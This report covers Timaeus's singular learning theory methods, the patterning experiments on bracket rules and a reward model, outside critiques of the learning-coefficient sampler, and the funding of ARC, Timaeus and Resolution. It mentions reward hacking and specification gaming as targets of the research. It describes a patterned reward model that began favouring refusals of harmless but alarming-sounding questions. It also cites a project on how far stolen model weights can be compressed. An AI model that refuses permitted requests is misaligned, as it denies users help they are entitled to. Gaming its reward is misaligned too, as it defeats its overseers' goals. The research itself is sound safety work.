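The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that has the wanted effect, or comes as close to it as possible. In the toy model above, if the target is 0.0005 less slack in u and 0.0005 more in v, the result is 55% type A and 45% type B. Changing the mix cannot reduce slack in both, because raising the share of one type lowers the share of the other.

Wang and Murfet aim to control how a model generalises when several solutions do equally well in training. They suggest that patterning could one day help prevent specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the goal's purpose.

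#### The induction circuit

The first experiment used the 3-million-weight language model. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most strongly tied to the induction circuit. They then trained new models in which those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four models for each setting.

When the tokens were removed from the loss, induction heads almost never formed, and the susceptibilities to repeated phrases were about a tenth of their usual size. Giving the tokens 2 or 4 times their usual weight made the heads form sooner and work more strongly. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with the fourfold weight often had three. Removing the tokens also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

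This result shows that susceptibilities can pick out the data that a known circuit depends on. Someone who already understood induction heads could have guessed that a model needs repeated phrases to learn to copy them, so the result is weaker evidence about circuits that nobody has identified.

#### Two rules for brackets

In the second experiment, small transformers learned to classify whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. Two rules fit all the training data. The "nested" rule checks that every bracket closes properly, while the "equal count" rule only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The rules disagree on strings like "))((", which were absent from the training data and served as the test. A model that learned the nested rule scores near 1 on these strings, and one that learned the equal count rule scores near 0.

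The free energy formula implies that when two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, found two distinctive types of string, and generated more of each. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other and tend to close before they open, like "))((((". Both rules reject all of these strings, so the labels didn't favour either rule.

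| Training data | Average test score of 100 models |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. Strings of the other type moved some models towards the nested rule, but far from all.

The LLC measurements matched the theory in only one of the two cases. "Almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nested solution and hardly changed that of counting, as predicted. "Almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of counting, but they lowered it for both solutions, and more for the nested one. The models shifted in the predicted direction, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

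The result bears on ARC's problem of the two reporters, in which more easy examples add the same amount to both losses. The added bracket strings also contributed equally to both losses, yet they changed which rule the models learned. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise treats as a mathematical problem the question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data.

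But Wang and Murfet already had models that followed each rule, and a test to tell them apart. For ARC's hard cases, nobody has a reporter known to be honest on which to measure susceptibilities. The approach also depends on an unproven link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

### A reward model with 9 billion weights

Wang and colleagues, now at Resolution, published the first test of patterning on a practical problem in September 2026. They studied a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. The model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and it converts the difference between their scores into the probability that the higher-scoring answer is better. A 2-point difference means a probability of 88%.

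Reward models tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, because in the training data the better answer is often the longer one. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this. On its Easy questions the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal questions the styles match, and on Hard questions the wrong answer is more elaborate. A model that judges by style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues built from Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 42% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

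They calculated how strongly each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each set of questions. They then used the formula to find weights that would raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and retrained the model from scratch with those weights. For the 5.3% of pairs that got a negative weight, they swapped which answer counted as better.

| Average accuracy over five runs (%) | Ordinary training | Patterning with 3 targets | Patterning with 15 targets |
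|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The model relied less on style, but it did not get better at judging answers overall. Wang and colleagues got a similar gain on Hard, at best, by suppressing formatting features while the model runs, though they used different reward models. Their method needs no training, while estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end Nvidia processors. Training on much more data helps far more. A similar-sized reward model that another group trained on 26 million selected pairs scored 86.5% on Hard.

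#### Tracing a side effect to its cause

With the three-target version, the new model often preferred a refusal when a harmless question sounded alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the Easy versions of these questions in RM-Bench fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs that might explain this and found 2,112 in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, against 0.97 for all pairs. When they reset the weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy on those questions fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the gain on Hard remained. This is the clearest case so far of Timaeus's methods linking a change in a fairly large model's behaviour to particular training data and confirming the link by experiment. The version with 15 targets, which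 set separate goals for each subject, largely avoided the problem but lost more on RewardBench 2.

Reweighting pairs by length alone did far worse, so the weights weren't simply a penalty on length. The weights that Wang and colleagues had calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on others in the same family, raising accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family. If this holds more widely, developers could calculate the weights on a small model and apply them to a larger one of the same design.

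#### How far the evidence goes

Wang and colleagues took both their targets and their main test from RM-Bench, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark was a completely fresh test. The changes in the data were also far larger than the formula allows for. In the toy model, going from half type A to all type A made the prediction wrong by a factor of two, and here the requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues use the formula only to choose a direction, and find the strength by trial and error.

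The most relevant finding for safety is an accidental change in how the model treated refusals, which Wang and colleagues later repaired. They describe style bias as a relatively simple problem. Flattery and reward hacking are harder to target, because no benchmark separates them from real quality as neatly as RM-Bench separates style from correctness. A reward model is only one step in making a chatbot. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model would behave better, and they propose targeting the chatbot's own behaviour next.

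## Tests and criticisms of Timaeus's measurements

Timaeus's own researchers ran most of the experiments that support the local learning coefficient (LLC) and susceptibilities. Outsiders have criticised the underlying theory since 2023, and in 2026 three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested the LLC on a language model with a billion weights. Their results are mixed and cast doubt on the sampler that most of the earlier work used.

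### Whether the theory explains generalisation

A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits, usually classifies new pictures well, even though many other settings of its weights would fit the training pictures and fail on new ones. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that singular learning theory (SLT) doesn't explain why training avoids those settings. Early posts about SLT had given some readers the impression that it did.

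Watanabe's Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, but Skalse objected that a low coefficient needn't mean a simple function. That depends on how the model turns weights into functions, and Watanabe's theorem leaves this open. His example was a model with 15 weights that can represent any polynomial up to degree 4:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

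If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, most people would guess something simple, such as f(x) = 1. Skalse argued that this model would prefer x⁴, because the weights can vary in more ways without changing that function.

The example doesn't quite work. If the loss compares the polynomials at many inputs, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 to the coefficient, whether its correct value is 0 or 1. So f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ tie at 5/2, and the higher multiplicity of f(x) = 1 slightly favours it. Daniel Murfet, whose work Timaeus builds on, replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower coefficient, but agreed that someone could build a model with the flaw Skalse described. Lau and colleagues' contrived model, in which a random lookup table has a lower coefficient than copying, has that flaw.

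Murfet then separated two questions. One is how a model with far more weights than classical statistics allows can generalise at all. He thinks SLT comes close to answering this, because the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data, as Levine sets out, is about:

λ/n

A regular model with a million weights has a λ of 500,000, so with a million examples its error is 0.5. A model with the same number of weights but a λ of 720 would have an error of about 0.0007.

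The other question is why neural networks, of all such models, generalise well on real data. Murfet wrote that existing results are "far from resolving" it, and Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some of the writing about SLT had misled people. He now thought SLT was valuable for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* also suggested listing what people want from the theory beside what it currently provides.

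They still disagreed about what to study. Skalse thinks neural networks generalise because far more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complex ones. He argued that SLT adds nothing once someone assumes this. Murfet answered that it is real progress to reduce the puzzle to why λ and a few related quantities are small. Skalse's criticism defeats the claim that SLT has explained generalisation, but it doesn't undermine the LLC as a measurement. He expected a low coefficient to go with simplicity in real networks, and wouldn't have been surprised if SLT gave a good account of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later, suddenly, learns the general rule.

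### Bayesian learning, gradient descent and "phase transitions"

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, but neural networks are trained by gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper by supporters of SLT, acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, but says the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments. Skalse doesn't count the difference against SLT, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A commenter on his post thought the difference mattered more than many people realise, since networks that could learn the rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the answers instead.

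According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), theorists have connected gradient descent to Bayesian sampling only by assuming that the loss has no flat directions at its minimum. This assumption isn't true in general, and SLT is mainly concerned with the cases where it fails.

The theorems of singular learning theory also describe what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that they hold for large enough datasets, but warns that with realistic amounts of data the errors could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights.

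This gap also makes the term "phase transition" ambiguous. It can mean a Bayesian learner switching solutions as it gets more examples, or a network changing during training on a fixed dataset. Watanabe's theory doesn't predict when the second kind of change will happen.

Ben Cullen and colleagues worked through this distinction for grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They studied two-layer networks that square their hidden activations and learn to add numbers modulo a prime p. They derived formulas for the LLC, including one for a typical exact solution with K hidden neurons:

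λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each neuron has 3p weights, but one direction doesn't affect the network's output because the incoming weights can grow while the outgoing ones shrink to compensate. The formula holds until the network has enough neurons to represent every function of this kind.

In their account, the memorising solution has a higher LLC than the general one, and both have almost no training loss, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the general solution. They attribute the long delay to gradient descent. In their experiments, the estimated LLC tracked the start of generalisation. This independently supports using the LLC to follow training, though only in very small networks.

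In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the speed of phase transitions depends on free energy the way a chemical reaction's speed depends on its energy barrier. He also measured how the local learning coefficient (LLC) grows as a problem gets harder. Some experiments on small models reproduced known scaling laws, and others departed from the theory.

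Timaeus speaks of developmental stages, which avoids having to decide whether a phase transition has taken place, since anyone can locate the plateaus in an LLC curve. Carroll, a co-author of the study of two small transformers, wrote that this method doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset. But a plateau doesn't show that Watanabe's formula explains the change.

### Trusting the sampler

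Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows what can go wrong when researchers estimate the LLC in the middle of training, away from a minimum of the loss. Suppose the loss near the current weights is a straight slope of steepness g with no curvature at all. The usual estimator then gives:

−(t · h · g)²

Here t is nβ, which sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss, and h is how far the pull lets the sampler move. With t = 1,000, h = 0.1 and a slope g of 0.01, the estimate is −1, although a true LLC can't be negative. An estimate made during training therefore partly reflects the slope and the chosen value of h.

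Cai also studied an estimator that uses the variance of the sampled losses, so it needs no reference loss. Small batches add noise to this variance. In five small digit classifiers, the noise made up an average of 77.5% of the variance at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted it, the measure fell in mid-training and then rose again, a pattern not visible in the raw variance. Timaeus's usual estimator averages the losses, so this noise should mostly cancel, but the slope still affects the estimate.

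Researchers guard against such errors by calibrating the sampler. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tried many settings and looked for a range where the estimate did not depend on the step size. Some samplers diverged during this calibration. After calibrating, they ran eight samplers for 4,000 steps each and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

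A stable range is a good sign but doesn't prove that the value is correct. *From Global to Local* reports that the standard sampler can return plausible but wrong numbers without warning. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings, and one of them returns no number when the step is too large.

### An independent test on a billion-weight model

Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of UCLA asked whether the LLC would agree with a circuit found by other means. Their paper, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, uses Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 checkpoints saved during training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons), for a total of 144 components.

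#### A circuit found by interventions alone

The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". A known algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Ji and colleagues could therefore calculate what the network needed to track at every position. With four types of bracket, the finished model's top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too.

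They switched off each component in turn, restored components until most of the performance came back, and used other standard tests to work out what each one did. This gave a circuit of 26 components, in which some identify the token, others update the stack, and later ones find the required bracket type and produce the answer. On new strings, removing the stack information from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left it at about 60%. The circuit is a fair check on the LLC because they found it without measuring the loss geometry.

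#### Fisher information and the LLC

If one weight has Fisher information F and moves by a small amount δ, the difference between the model's old and new predictions is about:

½Fδ²

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With F = 4 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.02. The sum of F over a component's weights is the Fisher trace, which describes how sharply the loss curves as those weights change.

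The LLC is meant to go further. If the loss is w⁴, the Fisher information at the minimum is zero, but the LLC is 1/4. When the loss is shaped like a bowl, though, the estimator depends only on the curvatures μᵢ in different directions:

estimate = ½ Σ s·μᵢ / (1 + s·μᵢ)

The number s combines the strength of the preference for low loss with how far the weights may move. For two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, the estimate at s = 0.001 is about 0.046. Nearly all of that comes from the steeper direction, so the estimate behaves like the Fisher trace. At s = 100 the estimate is about 0.995, because each direction contributes almost 1/2, so the estimate is about half the number of directions that the data constrain.

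Ji and colleagues checked which of these the estimator was measuring. At the final checkpoint, with a moderate value of s, LLC estimates ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 would mean the same order). At larger s, curvature typically explained all but about 0.03% of the estimate. As long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions, the LLC estimate for a single component gave almost no information beyond curvature.

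Pairs of components showed some sign of carrying extra information. A measure of how changing one component alters the network's response to another, calculated beyond the Fisher information, correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the effect of removing both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

#### How closely geometry followed the circuit

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more when Ji and colleagues switched them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and was slightly negative for attention heads alone. The natural-text test had only 177 scored positions, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit on that kind of text.

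They then followed both quantities through training. Between consecutive checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in the effect of removing it. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. But each component's Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the median effect across the whole model, and 0.26 with the effect for a randomly chosen other component. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that the whole model shares, so it is weak evidence that geometry can be used to locate a particular mechanism as it forms.

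Two other measures were more specific to each component. One was the Fisher information for scaling a component's whole output slightly up or down. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, which isn't very surprising, because removing a component amounts to scaling its output to zero.

The other was the estimate at large s, the version closest to an LLC. It followed changes in the components outside the circuit fairly well (0.47) but hardly followed those inside it (0.09). This can happen when part of the circuit becomes much more important without constraining any new directions. Suppose a component's output is sθ, with random noise of variance 1, and the trained weight is θ = 1. Its LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

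Practical estimates of the LLC also depend on how the weights are scaled, although the true LLC does not. Ji and colleagues mostly measured each move relative to the typical size of the weights. When they instead let all weights move by the same absolute amount, the correlation at the final checkpoint rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the artificial task and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text.

#### A sampler that leaves the neighbourhood

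Ji and colleagues tested whether the LLC sampler stays near the trained weights by running it with the standard settings of Timaeus's devinterp software on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, weights had moved a median distance of about three times their typical size at the smaller step size and seven times at the larger one. None of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed about the same.

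Random noise accounts for most of the weights' movement. With a step size of 0.00001, noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001), or 0.04, which is much larger than a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The estimates were also negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases at the smaller step size, because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the small batch of bracket strings.

With the settings Ji and colleagues had tuned for their larger survey, the full model's average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6. A model that guessed at random among Pythia's 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

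A stronger pull towards the trained weights doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size would require a pull about 7,000 times the standard setting. The loss would then hardly influence where the sampler goes, and the result would reflect only the average curvature nearby. Ji and colleagues instead drew the weights directly from a narrow range and checked that the predictions hardly changed.

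This finding casts doubt on earlier LLC estimates for large pretrained models, including Timaeus's on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but it doesn't refute them. Ji and colleagues didn't rerun those studies with their original settings, and their sampling runs were short and used only bracket strings. The finding also has little bearing on the model with 3 million weights, on which Timaeus got its best-known results.

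A sampler that moves too far from the solution doesn't produce LLCs in Watanabe's sense, but its estimates may still help predict behaviour. In the UCLA study, such estimates tracked the model's growing ability to locate the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the local measures did, though they didn't track it from one checkpoint to the next (0.02). The patterning weights for the reward model also had roughly the intended effect after retraining, whether or not the sampler had stayed close to the solution.

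### Theory from other groups

Mathematicians outside Timaeus have started calculating exact values and bounds that could help check its estimates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) cites Timaeus's experiments as a reason to do so. Its bound treats each unneeded hidden neuron like a shopper in a store where prices rise from one shelf to the next. The neuron's outgoing weights set how many items the shopper wants, and its incoming weights set the budget.

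For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons, one output and a smooth activation function called swish, and its correct output is always zero. The bound on its learning coefficient is half the number of items a shopper can buy with a budget of 2, if the shopper wants two items that cost 1 and 2. The shopper can buy the first item and half of the second, so the bound is half of 1.5, or 0.75. Classical statistics would give 2, which is half the network's four weights. For networks with one input, the bound matches the exact values that earlier work had found.

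*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives a bound that grows more slowly than the width of the hidden layer. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, found a kind of singular point in polynomial networks where the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters left after removing the network's symmetries. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) starts from the LLC to study models with more parameters than data. These papers build on the concept, but none tests whether the LLC reveals anything useful about a language model.

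### Which claims have outside support

| Claim | Evidence from outside Timaeus | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The LLC follows important changes during training | Cullen and colleagues found this for grokking | Confirmed in very small networks |
| A component's LLC reflects its role | Ji and colleagues found agreement on artificial brackets, much less on natural text, and little beyond curvature | Weakened for large models |
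| The standard sampler measures the LLC of a large language model | In Pythia-1B it moved weights by several times their size | Weakened |
| Gradient descent prefers the solutions a Bayesian learner would | Some support in small models | Untested in large ones |
| Susceptibilities sort text by function and can guide the choice of training data | No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments | Untested |

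Ji and colleagues hope that measuring geometry throughout training could show when a new capability forms, but they point out that geometry alone can't identify the computation behind a change. Even if the LLC were reliable, a developer who saw it jump would still have to find out whether the model had learned something harmless, such as matching brackets, or something dangerous, such as deception.

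In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) makes the longer-term case by comparing AI to the steam engine, which people had to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. He wants a theory that relates training data to the structure inside a model, both to interpret finished models and to align new ones. Patterning is the most direct attempt at this so far, so a developer would probably learn more from an independent repetition of the reward-model experiment than from another test of the LLC.

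## Staff, money and computing power

Another group could probably afford the computing needed to repeat the reward-model experiment. The largest calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end Nvidia processors, which would cost about $6,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Many experiments by ARC and Timaeus needed much less computing. Staff cost far more, and until 2026 neither organisation had many researchers.

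### ARC's income and spending

Siviq, a site that republishes US charities' annual tax returns, has ARC's for 2023, which also gives totals for 2022. Grantable, a database for grant seekers, has the totals for 2021 and 2024. According to Intellispect, another such site, ARC had 8 employees at the end of 2022.

| Year | People | Income | Spending | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano, alone at first | $0.48M | $0.15M | Not public |
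| 2022 | 8 employees, theory and evaluations | $4.47M | $1.43M | Open Philanthropy, FTX Foundation |
| 2023 | 28 employees, theory and evaluations | $10.04M | $6.27M | Open Philanthropy, others not public |
| 2024 | At least 5 theory researchers | $5.22M | $9.05M | Open Philanthropy, others not public |
| 2026 | 6 authors on the random-network paper | No figures | No figures | UK AI Security Institute |

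These totals overstate the size of ARC's theory group because they include the evaluations team that became METR. In 2023 ARC spent $4,163,939 on evaluations and $938,180 on theory, plus $1.17 million on management and fundraising for both. If theory's share of that $1.17 million was the same as its share of research spending, about 18%, the theory work cost roughly $1.15 million. ARC used the theory money to hire two people, host five visiting researchers, run the matrix-completion contest and do some early experiments. ARC also received donated services and facilities worth $0.71 million, which its spending total leaves out.

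ARC's spending rose again in 2024, but about half of the total was a single $4.5 million grant, almost certainly to METR. ARC had said that the evaluations project would become a separate legal entity that year, and Kindora, another grants database, lists the recipient in Covina, California, where ARC also had its postal address.

The remaining $4.5 million included some pay for evaluations staff. METR's first tax return, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $363,474 that a related organisation paid to five of METR's staff. That organisation appears to be ARC, because it also paid Kyle Scott, the treasurer of both charities, $94,127, the same amount as in ARC's own return. The theory group's president and four researchers (Hilton, Xu, Neyman, Lecomte and Matolcsi) earned $1.10 million between them. The theory work in 2024 therefore cost between $1.1 million and just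 over $4 million. METR raised $13.6 million that year, probably including ARC's grant, and spent $8.2 million.

In 2022, ARC spent $262,000 on grants and prizes, 18% of its total spending. Most of the $262,000 was probably prize money from the ELK contest.

### Who paid for ARC's work

ARC's published tax return omits its donors' names, as US law allows, but other sources list two grants in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation had given ARC over $260,000 by July, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. In November it recommended another $1,250,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which copies the foundation's grant listings. The two grants total less than a tenth of the $20.2 million ARC received from 2021 to 2024, so most of the money came from other donors or later grants. Holden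 Karnofsky, who had helped lead Open Philanthropy, sat on ARC's board until April 2023.

ARC also accepted $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. After the collapse, ARC said it would return the money. Its balance sheet is consistent with this, with $1.25 million under "other liabilities" at the end of 2022 and nothing there a year later. But ARC doesn't name the creditor in its tax return, and the entry could instead be an advance on Open Philanthropy's November grant, which was for exactly the same amount. The balance sheet alone therefore doesn't prove that ARC repaid FTX.

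The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later became a funder through its Alignment Project, a £30 million programme. Wu and colleagues thank the project for funding their paper on random networks but don't give the amount. They also thank Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and now the leader of Resolution, for comments on a draft.

### Timaeus

Timaeus had a much smaller budget than ARC. Timaeus (2025) reports the organization's staff and funding at two dates, and Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus* lists grants it received in 2025.

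| Date | People | Money | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | $145,000 starting budget | Not named |
| 2024 | Growing from 4 to 8 | No annual figure | Not named |
| Early 2025 | 8, soon up to 12 | About $2.5M for the year | Open Philanthropy ($1,557,000 in two grants); a further $276,000 grant |
| From June 2026 | Leaders and researchers join Resolution | $160M, to Resolution | Coefficient Giving |

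The $145,000 was a starting budget and the $2.5 million was a year's funding, so the 17-fold rise doesn't measure annual growth. Open Philanthropy's two grants could have covered up to 62% of the 2025 funding, depending on how long Timaeus had to spend them. With 8 to 12 people, Timaeus had about $210,000 to $310,000 a year per person, including computing.

Timaeus was already working with AISI by then. In one joint project, they aimed to use singular learning theory to tell whether a model had passed a test by memorising answers. In the other, they studied how far a thief could compress a model's weights, which affects how hard the weights would be to smuggle out. Timaeus planned to finish both projects by April 2025.

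### What the experiments cost to run

The papers give enough detail for rough estimates, based on a processor that does 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

**Random networks.** Wu and colleagues checked their algorithms by running each network on 17 billion (2³⁴) inputs. Their deepest networks had 13 tables of 256 × 256 weights, and each run takes about two operations per weight. For five networks, the total is:

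2 · 13 · 256² · 2³⁴ · 5 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

The calculation would take the processor about 80 minutes and cost about $4. Hilton's 2024 pay works out to about $158 an hour, so $4 would pay for about a minute and a half of his time.

This figure is misleading because it covers only one part of the finished paper. The test on rare events used 205 networks, and if each needed as many inputs, that test alone would have cost about $60. The estimate also leaves out failed versions of the algorithms and the time of six researchers, which was almost certainly the main expense. It can't be used to estimate the cost of ARC's full plan either, because following a model's training would cost more as the developer's own training bill grew.

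**The LLC of a billion-weight model.** An update of the LLC sampler, like a training step, takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Suppose each step uses 32 passages of 1,024 tokens, and the researchers run four samplers for 300 steps each. This is in line with Timaeus's finding that a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent results, even for large models. For a model with a billion weights, the total is:

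6 · 10⁹ · 32 · 1,024 · 1,200 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 2.2 hours of processor time, or $7. Timaeus had worried that larger models would need far more samples, but found that the number needed grew much more slowly than the number of weights.

But consistent results can all be wrong in the same way, and the UCLA test on Pythia-1B gave reason to doubt the standard sampler. Researchers may also have to repeat the calculation many times to find good settings, and a single estimate is rarely enough. Following each of Pythia-1B's 144 components through its 154 saved checkpoints would take 22,176 estimates and cost about $145,000.

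The 2,000 hours for calculating susceptibilities on the 9-billion-weight reward model are a reported figure, so the rental price is the only assumption in the $6,000 estimate. The estimate leaves out repeated training runs and the search for good settings. The largest commercial models may have around a trillion weights. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same calculation on a model that size would take about 220,000 hours and cost about $670,000, more than a quarter of Timaeus's funding for 2025.

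### AI assistance

AI assistance could make computing as expensive as staff. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work. Neither ARC nor Resolution appears to have published what it pays for this, but simple assumptions allow a rough estimate.

An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $108 a day, or $39,000 a year, if the provider charges $25 per million tokens. A researcher who kept ten such agents busy would spend about $390,000 a year, more than Hilton earned in 2024. Idle time and falling prices would lower the bill, but agents often read far more text than they write, and providers charge for that too.

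ARC spent $638,000 on information technology in 2023, about 10% of its total spending. Much of that was probably for the evaluations team, which was running AI agents at the time.

### Christiano's return

Christiano stayed on ARC's board while he worked elsewhere. ARC's 2024 tax return lists him as working 15 minutes a week without pay, and lists Hilton as president. In August 2026 Christiano became executive director, and Hilton is now vice president of research.

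Christiano plans to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research. He also works one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and still advises governments and AI developers. He has said he may do more of that work again later.

Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly over the next few months, though he has set no target. His first two vacancies are for people who would support the researchers. An automation lead would build tools for AI-assisted work, make ARC's use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. A chief of staff would manage hiring, funding, communication and almost everything else outside the research. Christiano says many of these tasks would otherwise fall to him. ARC plans to open a new hiring round for researchers within months.

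Christiano thinks ARC is unlikely to achieve its most ambitious goals, but he gave up other options to work there because he thinks the safety community undervalues this type of research.

### How Resolution began

Resolution's founders plan a much larger organisation, and in June 2026 they set a target of 40 to 80 full-time equivalent staff within two years. The seven founding members are Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. More researchers from both organisations joined them. The main office is in Berkeley, California, and some staff work remotely from places such as London and Melbourne.

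The founders first hoped to raise $100–150 million, and at least ten times more if they could show that many lines of research could proceed in parallel. In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it the foundation's biggest technical AI safety grant so far.

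The full grant is about eight times ARC's total income from 2021 to 2024, including the evaluations team's money, and 64 times Timaeus's funding for 2025. Resolution will use part of it for small grants to other researchers. It will pay for AI models that help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but won't do large training runs. It plans to pay staff well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the company shares that leading AI developers give their employees.

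If each employee cost $400,000 a year in pay, office space and other expenses, 40 people would cost $16 million a year and 80 would cost $32 million. The firm part of the grant would cover 80 people for more than three years, not counting computing costs. This leaves room for heavy spending on AI, at least while the organisation is growing. Such spending would fit the founders' view that most of the benefit would come from successful automation, which uses many tokens.

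#### What happened to Timaeus

Timaeus no longer seems to operate as a separate research group. Its head of research and three other members of its leadership and staff helped found Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. Wang and colleagues published the reward-model study at Resolution. It is unclear whether the charity still exists as a legal entity, perhaps to hold grants or finish old projects. Resolution plans to have several research divisions, and singular learning theory, Timaeus's focus, is one of many areas it might cover.

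### The case for a large organisation

Resolution's founders argue that small alignment nonprofits have not yet changed how companies build their most advanced models and have little time left to do so. They think artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They give four main reasons for doing more of the work in one organization.

**Automation needs engineers.** Coding agents improved quickly from late 2025, and AI models have begun to make progress on research problems in mathematics. The founders want people and AI systems to develop theories together, using both proofs and experiments to catch mistakes. They expect to start with ordinary tools, such as one that has a model from one company check the work of another company's model. A group of eight can hardly spare the engineers to build and maintain such tools.

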